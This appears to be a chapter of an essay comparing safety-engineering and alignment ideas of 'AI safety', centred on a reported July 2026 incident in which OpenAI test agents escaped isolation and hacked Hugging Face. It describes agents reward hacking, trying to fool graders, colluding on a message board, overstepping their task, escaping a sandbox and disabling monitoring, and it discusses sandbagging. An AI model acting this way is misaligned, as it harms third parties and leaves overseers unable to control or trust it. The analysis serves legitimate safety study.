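The institutes' international network also changed its name. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations that aim to "advance AI safety". In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the change reflected the network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. The membership stayed the same, and the Canadian and Singaporean institutes kept "safety" in their names.

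"Measurement" is a more accurate word than "safety" for what the members do, and it implies less, because an institute can measure a risk without claiming that the risk is acceptable.

The network has since moved a little closer to engineering practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper records. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change it.

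Singapore's institute went further and advised evaluators on how to test AI systems "as opposed to models". It recommends identifying the relevant risks, building realistic test environments, using representative data, and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. An evaluator who did this for the dose tool would run the model on the hospital's own records and have a good chance of noticing the missing unit label. The evaluator could then report how often patients would receive an overdose, but someone else would have to decide what rate is acceptable.

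## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hundreds of agents took part, though no person had told them to. Khlaaf and West had treated fears about models acting on their own as speculation, but these agents exceeded their instructions and harmed another company. The attack is equally a problem for the AI laboratories, which had treated safety largely as a property of the model, because OpenAI's test computers, monitoring and management decisions failed too.

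### What happened

The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the break-in and the company's response. METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and wrote.

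OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it left off the filters that block hacking in its public products. The agents ran on computers that should have had no connection to the internet or to one another.

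From 8 July, agents got onto the internet and left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 had used this message board by 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with filters on.

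The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control over parts of its systems, collected credentials and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

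Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken over part of its own research network. Its staff connected them with the attack the next day, and the company announced the connection on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

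Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face shut them out. A large share stopped at the same moment, early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. An engineer could not count this as a safeguard, because nobody knows whether it would happen again.

### The engineer's account

An engineer using Leveson's method would begin with the losses. Hugging Face lost control of private code and credentials, and OpenAI lost control of part of its research network. No one was hurt, and the damage was far below what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. But Hugging Face would surely have listed a leak of its private code as a loss if OpenAI had asked before the test.

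The hazard was that agents with strong hacking skills and no filters had a route to computers outside the test. The worst-case conditions were that some Hugging Face users had left login details exposed online, Hugging Face's software had unknown flaws, and the attack began on a Saturday. OpenAI could control the route but none of these conditions.

That hazard existed for weeks before the attack, and people at OpenAI saw signs of it.

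| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
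| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service and overloaded it | Staff took the service offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents were misusing credentials on the research network | Staff began stopping the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The first three warnings came before the attack. The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend, because agents had just taken over an internal service and OpenAI had not yet worked out what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others within about a day.

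OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of its models during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitor by studying this incident.

The isolation also depended too heavily on one shared service. If a barrier stops all but one in 10,000 agents, about two out of 20,000 will get through. A second barrier of the same strength would reduce the chance that any agent passes both to about one in 5,000, but only if the barriers fail independently. When agents can leave messages, one that gets through can tell all the others how. The engineer would have treated the message board as a serious failure even before anyone used it for an attack.

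Decisions about who could stop a test and how much risk was acceptable were made at a level above these controls. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. It also says that agents' behavior does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incidents. One team saw agents behaving strangely in May and another saw a compromised service in July, but neither had all the information.

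The technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Many accidents look like a rare confluence afterward. This combination was less surprising than the phrase suggests, because OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and agents had been leaving messages since May.

### The alignment researcher's account

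An alignment researcher would ask why the agents attacked anyone at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four causes in the models' behavior: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend), persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals.

The research model had learned some of this in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to change the time on a social media post, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine instead, and was rewarded too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

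The agents then faced many tasks in ExploitGym that they could not do. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They set out to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked. METR thinks this motive mattered more than stealing answers, the motive the technical report emphasizes. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. They could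 have passed by submitting the flag.

The wish to pass does not fully explain the attack, because some agents accepted almost certain failure on their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", paused, and then continued after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate when they were trained on shared tasks, and then also cooperated in situations where they should have kept apart. More than 90 percent of the message board's established users joined the attack. A few refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

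There is less independent evidence for this account than for the damage. METR infers the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what produced their actions. METR had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR warns that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. The scope METR and OpenAI agreed on also excluded how the behavior arose in training, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's analysis.

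The agents' instructions limited them to one flaw, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The attack was misalignment that harmed a third party, so critics can no longer call such harm hypothetical. It is weaker evidence for the older fear of a machine with lasting goals of its own, because the agents were trying to get a high test score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

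### The remedies

The two accounts lead to different remedies, and OpenAI adopted some from each.

| Remedy | Which account calls for it | OpenAI's response by late August |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the routes from high-risk tests to the internet | Engineer's | Barred direct and indirect access, with a limited exception for stored web content |
| Use barriers that do not fail together | Engineer's | Added two separate layers of network isolation |
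| Monitor the agents' written reasoning during tests | Both | Required this in training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Decide in advance when staff must stop a test | Engineer's | Told staff to pause after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping | Alignment researcher's | Began expanding this training |
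| Teach agents to distrust instructions from unknown agents | Alignment researcher's | Began building training tasks for this |
| Have someone independent approve a restart | Engineer's | Left review to its own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board |

Better behavior by agents would not be enough on its own to prevent such an attack. According to OpenAI, agents tested after the incident were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But if the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, from 700 to seven, the attack might still have happened, because a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

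Better barriers alone would not be enough either. The agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about, and a more capable model will probably find more of them. An agent that stops when its task is impossible is less likely to look for flaws in the barriers around it.

OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, Axios reported on 18 August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. A pause is a stronger measure than a warning or a new filter, because a model that isn't running can't attack anyone, but it lasts only as long as the company accepts the delay.

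On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were in place, an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to California's later complaint against OpenAI. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents' reaching the internet and the alert that exposed them. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape but still could not stop a run promptly.

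The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. Three days after news of that pause, the company proposed safety cases for training.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A safety engineer would want the monitor to run on a system that the agents can't reach, so that they can't tamper with it.

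### Other incidents and calls for investigation

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said in 2026 that their AI systems had hacked into computer systems without authorization. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. In its work on the Hugging Face attack, METR had much less freedom than American air accident investigators, who decide what to examine and can demand records. It had to agree its questions with OpenAI. Six of the seven were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, but the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also set the dates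 METR could cover, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. It received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

Kapoor and Narayanan responded that developers should spend more on limiting and monitoring agents, which is close to the engineer's account. Their earlier argument that safety is not a property of the model fits the incident fairly well, because the same GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the attack was also running in public products with more protection around it. But the model still mattered, since most of the attackers ran on a model that had learned to probe its surroundings.

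Politicians focused on OpenAI's management. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions in September and called it reckless to have continued testing after staff detected the behavior (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes the model as "released", but OpenAI used it only for internal research.

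### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, compared AI to a car or a toy and said that companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". He rejected the idea of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The larger figure counts losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks.

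OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a poor defense of resuming testing on 7 July. If several carmakers found the same fault in their brakes, each would still have to keep its own test cars off public roads.

California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). This is partly right. OpenAI could hardly have predicted which unknown flaws its agents would find or that they would choose Hugging Face. But agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, and had even used other people's credentials on Hugging Face's site. That was enough for an engineer to know that the agents' route to the internet had to be closed, even without knowing who the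 victim would be.

California's other main claim is that OpenAI deceived the public, partly by assuring it that testing took place under strict controls with constant oversight. If a court finds that OpenAI gave those assurances, this would be a clearer case of safety-washing than a misleading benchmark score, because the assurances describe how people ran a particular system and investigators can compare them with the company's logs. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has refused to hand over detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

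No court had tested these allegations when California filed them, and no Senate or state inquiry is known to have published findings by early December. California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the order would probably matter more than the penalties to other companies whose computers an agent could reach.

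## Definitions proposed to cover both meanings

Safety engineers and alignment researchers could each explain only part of the attack on Hugging Face. Several researchers have proposed definitions of AI safety that both groups might use, and others have tried to combine the two approaches in a hazard analysis and in law.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, stays close to the engineers' definition of safety. He defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first six words are the 1990 definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, and he adds the cause of the harm.

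Habli's term "use" covers the software, its equipment, its surroundings and the people who work with it. It also covers political factors, such as a health service relying too heavily on AI because it is short of staff. The use of AI can also cause harm indirectly. If the hospital's dose tool suggests an overdose and a nurse gives it, the use of AI has contributed to the harm even though a person made the final decision.

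He is more cautious about which harms count, and keeps those that safety engineers already recognise, including psychological harm. He argues that discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy matter whether they belong to AI safety or to the wider subject of responsible AI, and that engineers should include them where they are causally relevant. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but a company couldn't use it to decide whether to call a biased product unsafe.

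Habli also makes the usual distinction between accidents and malicious harm, which he treats as a security event. Surgery is an unusual case because a surgeon cuts the patient on purpose, and the expected benefit justifies the cut.

The definition is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, partly because, according to Habli, the companies building on them often can't see enough of the model and its data to estimate how likely a harm is.

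### Any research that prevents harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research rather than a state of safety. The field's boundary matters to them because it affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. They judge each candidate definition by whether it explains what existing research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm. They argue that their own definition, which covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, does best on both counts.

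They reject a definition limited to future catastrophes because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text containing both.

They are happy for AI researchers to borrow from safety engineers, but they object to counting a project as AI safety only if it uses engineering methods. That rule would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. A company could then claim to take safety seriously while ignoring both. They add that traditional safety engineering has never dealt with anything like an autonomous AI agent.

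This argument is stronger against a narrow idea of engineering than against Leveson's. She counts licensing, management and political processes among the things that keep a system safe, so a licensing rule for models would be one more control. The philosophical work is harder to fit in, but it could still identify hazards for engineers to analyze, as metallurgists tell bridge builders how steel cracks without being safety engineers themselves.

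Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad, but it excludes research on who should hold power over AI and work to get justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want laboratories to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

They classify research as AI safety by its aim, so a laboratory could do a great deal of it and still release a dangerous product. Their definition doesn't compete with Habli's, since a researcher could use theirs to define the field and his to define the result.

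### Dobbe's reply to the International AI Safety Report

The glossary of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its examples are dangerous information, use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. The report had 96 expert contributors, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel.

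In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe objects that this definition focuses mainly on what a model produces. The glossary also defines a "system" as a model plus components such as an interface and content filters, but not the people who use it. The pharmacists who check the dose tool's suggestions would not be part of such a system. Anyone who defined the system this way might overlook remedies such as staff training or a ban on a particular use.

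Dobbe thinks the report confuses safety with reliability. He notes that weather forecasts for airlines are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get new measurements and train for sudden changes. His example of a reliable but unsafe system is a face recognition program that works perfectly and helps someone persecute a minority. Under Habli's distinction that would be a security event, so even researchers who both start from system safety disagree about what "safety" covers.

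He also dislikes the report's phrase "unintended harm". Once a developer knows that a model malfunctions in a certain way, the harm is foreseeable, whatever the user intended. Calling it unintended may turn users into "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT raises the question of whether a user is being blamed for a foreseeable failure.

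Dobbe would often choose a simpler, single-purpose model for safety-critical work. Software has no physical limits, so developers tend to fix problems by adding more of it, until nobody fully understands what it should or shouldn't do. General-purpose models are an extreme case. But a simple model might make more dosing errors than a general one, so the hospital would have to compare the two complete systems to tell which was safer. Dobbe welcomes the report's brief discussion of system safety, which the executive summary omits.

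### How the word widened

Fearnley and Habli ask how "safety" came to cover so many things. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe how words about harm broaden in meaning. For example, in the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to behavior in offices and on the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because the word then covers new kinds of behavior. They also applied it to single or unintentional acts, which he calls vertical creep because the word then covers milder behavior.

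Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened to include new kinds of harm and milder harms. The new kinds are human extinction and injustice, such as discrimination by a lending program. The milder harms are to mood and emotional wellbeing.

They attribute most of this to the technology. Older systems did one job by fixed rules. A nuclear reactor, for example, can't reject a job applicant or deepen a teenager's loneliness. When AI systems began to do such things, people used the word "safety" for those dangers too. Politics also plays a part, because campaigners can make a problem seem more serious by calling it a safety issue.

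Concept creep is a rival explanation to the charge that AI companies co-opted the word "safety". Unlike co-option, it doesn't require someone who changed the meaning and gained from it. Many of the people who widened the term were critics of the industry, so it is hard to blame OpenAI for their definitions. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the British government for an "expansive" definition, and Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

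Concept creep explains only why more harms count as safety problems. Khlaaf and West complain mostly about the loss of methods such as hazard analysis and limits agreed in advance, and adding a harm to the list doesn't require abandoning those methods. Concept creep also doesn't explain a framework that counts only disasters with thousands of deaths. The meaning of "safety" may have widened through ordinary use while companies benefited from its vagueness. One sign of co-option would be a company using the broad sense in its advertising and a much narrower one in its commitments.

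Extinction is also an awkward example of a new kind of harm, since safety engineers have always counted death as a harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that the fear extends to people losing control of their future. They support their account with quotations but don't measure how often people used the word in each sense. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, rather than earlier and later uses of one word. Some of the apparent creep may therefore come from two traditions meeting.

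These definitions leave open whether widening the meaning of "safety" is good overall. A wider meaning encourages developers to look for more risks, and it requires writers of safety cases to specify which harm they are addressing. It can also make the field cover too much. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

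In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) propose that safety should cover psychological harm as well as physical harm, partly because of what social media did to its users. Guide 51 had already moved in this direction in 2014. They would leave out systemic harms such as entrenched injustice because current safety methods can't handle them. That reason is convincing for a harm like the slow decline of a democracy, but less convincing for discrimination in hiring, which a statistician can often measure quickly.

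### What 383 papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI safety researchers really spend their time on extinction. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. This gave them 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following references from 11 influential ones.

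They then read titles and abstracts, and finally full texts. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, that gave no clear safety motive, or that offered no lessons beyond one narrow application. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

They sorted these into eight types of risk. From most to least common, the types were:

1. Noise and outliers, such as wrongly labeled data or unusual inputs.
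2. Lack of monitoring, including models that nobody can interpret.
3. Misspecified systems, whose developers misunderstood what was needed.
4. Lack of control, including goals that differ from people's preferences.
5. Unsafe exploration, when a system learns by trying dangerous things.
6. Attacks designed to fool a model.
7. Conditions that change over time.
8. Undesirable behavior, such as resisting correction or tampering with rewards.

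The few papers on extinction belong to the last and smallest group. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk. She argues that societies may never agree on the chance of extinction but can agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits. She also wants a confidential database of AI near misses like the one in aviation.

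The review is good evidence that academic AI safety research covers much more than extinction. It is weaker evidence about the laboratories, because the search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most company reports and online forums, where much of the debate about extinction takes place. Searching for "robust" was also bound to turn up many papers on noise.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety fields. As they point out, their largest category fits reliability engineering well. But Leveson's central lesson is that a reliable part can belong to an unsafe system. They also excluded papers with no lessons beyond one application, so their final 383 papers may leave out some of the studies most like safety engineers' own work, such as a careful analysis of one hospital's dose tool.

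### Three cases

Suppose a company has 500 male and 500 female applicants, all equally qualified. Its software invites 70 of the men and 30 of the women to an interview. In a second case, someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it refuses. In a third, a model that is good at hacking deliberately fails a hacking test, so its testers think it is harmless.

| Definition of safety | Biased hiring | Refused weapons question | Model that deceives its testers |
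|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI | Unclear, though engineers should consider it where relevant | Included as a protection, although a poisoning would be a security event | No harm yet, but nobody can be confident that the risk is acceptable |
| Research that aims to reduce harm from AI | Included | Included, even if refusing prevents nothing | Included |
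| Control of hazards in a whole system | Included if those responsible list discrimination as a loss | Included as one control among several | Included as false information for whoever decides on release |
| Avoiding harmful outputs | Included | Included | Easy to miss, because a failed test looks harmless |
| Freedom from unacceptable risk of physical or psychological harm | Mostly excluded | Included | Depends on what the model could do later |

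The definitions differ most on the hiring case. If the software had treated both groups equally, about 20 more women would have had an interview. A manager using the last definition could truthfully call the software safe, but would need another word, such as "unfair", for what is wrong with it. Using separate words may be clearer, provided somebody in the company is responsible for fairness.

The deceptive model is the hardest case for the International AI Safety Report's definition, even though the report lists loss of control among its risks. The model's test answers don't harm anyone themselves, but what the testers do next might. Habli's definition covers this case better because it treats safety as something people can claim only with a certain degree of confidence. That confidence should fall if a model might be faking its results, even if the model never hurts anyone.

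### Who decides which risk is acceptable

None of these definitions sets a limit on acceptable risk. Habli comes closest to saying who should set one. He calls acceptability a social question rather than a technical one, and asks to whom a risk is acceptable and "given what else". He argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in the decision.

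Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, call the concept of safety "disputed and evolving" and decline to redefine it. The people who benefit from an AI system are often not the ones it harms. Coldicutt and colleagues give the example of cameras that protect workers on a dangerous site but depend on badly paid people elsewhere to label the images. Both groups would have a claim to take part in Habli's decision, but he doesn't say what should happen if they disagree.

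Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave even more open about what counts as harm. They say AI safety researchers largely take for granted that an outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it. An argument about whether the outcome is harmful would often fall outside the field.

Some alignment researchers have discussed limits far looser than those engineers use. In 2022 one of them, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, described an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. With eight billion people alive, a 50 percent chance that a billion die is a risk of one in 16 for each person. Starr's upper limit for nuclear power was one in 10,000 a year. The definition also excludes smaller disasters, so an AGI certain to kill 900 million people would count as safe.

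The researcher did not consider such a risk comfortable, but argued that an AGI "less than 50% likely to kill more than a billion people" would probably be too weak to be useful. If it were powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger, its developers would probably have solved most of the alignment problem and could easily make it much less dangerous. The researcher also expected people to destroy themselves with AI otherwise, so even odds would be an improvement.

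An engineer would ask for evidence that the risk would fall so easily. The researcher compared the task to finding an electronic circuit that is right slightly more than half the time. If a circuit is right 51 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from 10,000 runs is right about 98 percent of the time. That improvement depends on repeated runs, which are impossible once an AGI has killed a billion people.

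The same researcher preferred the word "alignment" because "safety" suggests never taking a risk, and pointed out that ordinary engineers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else. British safety law doesn't either, since it doesn't require a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Safety engineers and AI laboratories differ far more about how large a risk is tolerable, and who may accept it for everyone else, than about whether any risk is acceptable.

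### A hazard analysis of an AI company

People who disagree about definitions can still share a method. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies Leveson's method to an imagined AI company. An AI agent writes code and runs experiments for the staff, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so the company surrounds it with automatic monitors and human auditors. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement. The analysis has four steps:

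1. List the losses and hazards. Mylius names six losses and starts from 18 hazards. He follows one of them, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company. Reversing it gives a constraint, that the agent must not do so.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs give commands to which others, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could become unsafe.
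4. Work out why that might happen, and turn the reasons into safety requirements.

In the third and most distinctive step, an analyst asks whether a command could lead to a hazard if nobody gives it, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. In the hospital, one such command blocks a dose. The program might fail to block an overdose, or it might block a large dose that a patient urgently needs. It might block the dose only after the nurse has given it, or lift the block as soon as a tired doctor enters the same dose again. A test of whether the program recognizes excessive doses would reveal only the first problem.

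Mylius found possible causes in the software, people's judgment and the organization. The possible organizational causes included security staff who lacked the authority to stop the agent and pressure to finish research. He first published this in June 2025, 13 months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which authority to stop a test mattered a great deal.

The method can also use the laboratories' own tools. If a hazard can arise only when a model has a certain ability, the analysis shows where the company needs a capability threshold, and the company then uses the results of ability tests in the analysis. According to Mylius, the companies' frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. The method need not take a great deal of work. When Google tried it on the reliability of one of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months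 found defects, and correcting them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Mylius acknowledges that he hasn't shown this method to be better than other systematic ones. The safety case he compared it with was only a sketch, so finding gaps in it was fairly easy. His demonstration also depends on who draws up the list of losses. All six losses he lists would fall on the AI company, such as stolen research, a damaged reputation and a fine. He says a full analysis might add losses to others, for instance to national security. Unless it did, a company could follow every step correctly and never consider harm to a stranger whose computer the agent broke into. The method finds ways a hazard could arise, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability that one will.

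### Two kinds of safety in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines both approaches. It treats certain systems as high-risk because of their use, including hiring software and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Once these rules apply, a supplier will have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase Guide 51 also uses. The supplier will then have to reduce those risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

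For general-purpose models, the Act uses a meaning closer to the laboratories'. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model could pose "systemic risk", meaning serious effects that can spread widely. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer doesn't know who will use the model or for what.

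The Act therefore covers biased hiring under its rules for products and the weapons question mainly under its rules for models. A model that deceived its testers would undermine the tests that the rules for models require. Fearnley and Habli also find concept creep in the Act, because it bans some manipulative systems that cause psychological harm but doesn't define the term.

Dobbe doubts that the first set of rules will protect people's rights. The Act refers to rights and the environment, but its enforcement relies heavily on technical product standards, and he cites criticism that technology companies dominate the committees writing them. He also objects that the drafters of the code of practice for general-purpose models assigned technical and non-technical questions to separate groups, because accidents often arise from interactions between technical and non-technical factors.

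The supplier makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable. A maker of hiring software can usually assess its own product, while many medical devices need approval from an outside body. Public authorities can later challenge either judgment, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models what the models can and cannot do. The supplier of the hospital's dose tool could cite this requirement when asking how often the model misplaces a decimal point, although the Act does not require the developer to measure that.
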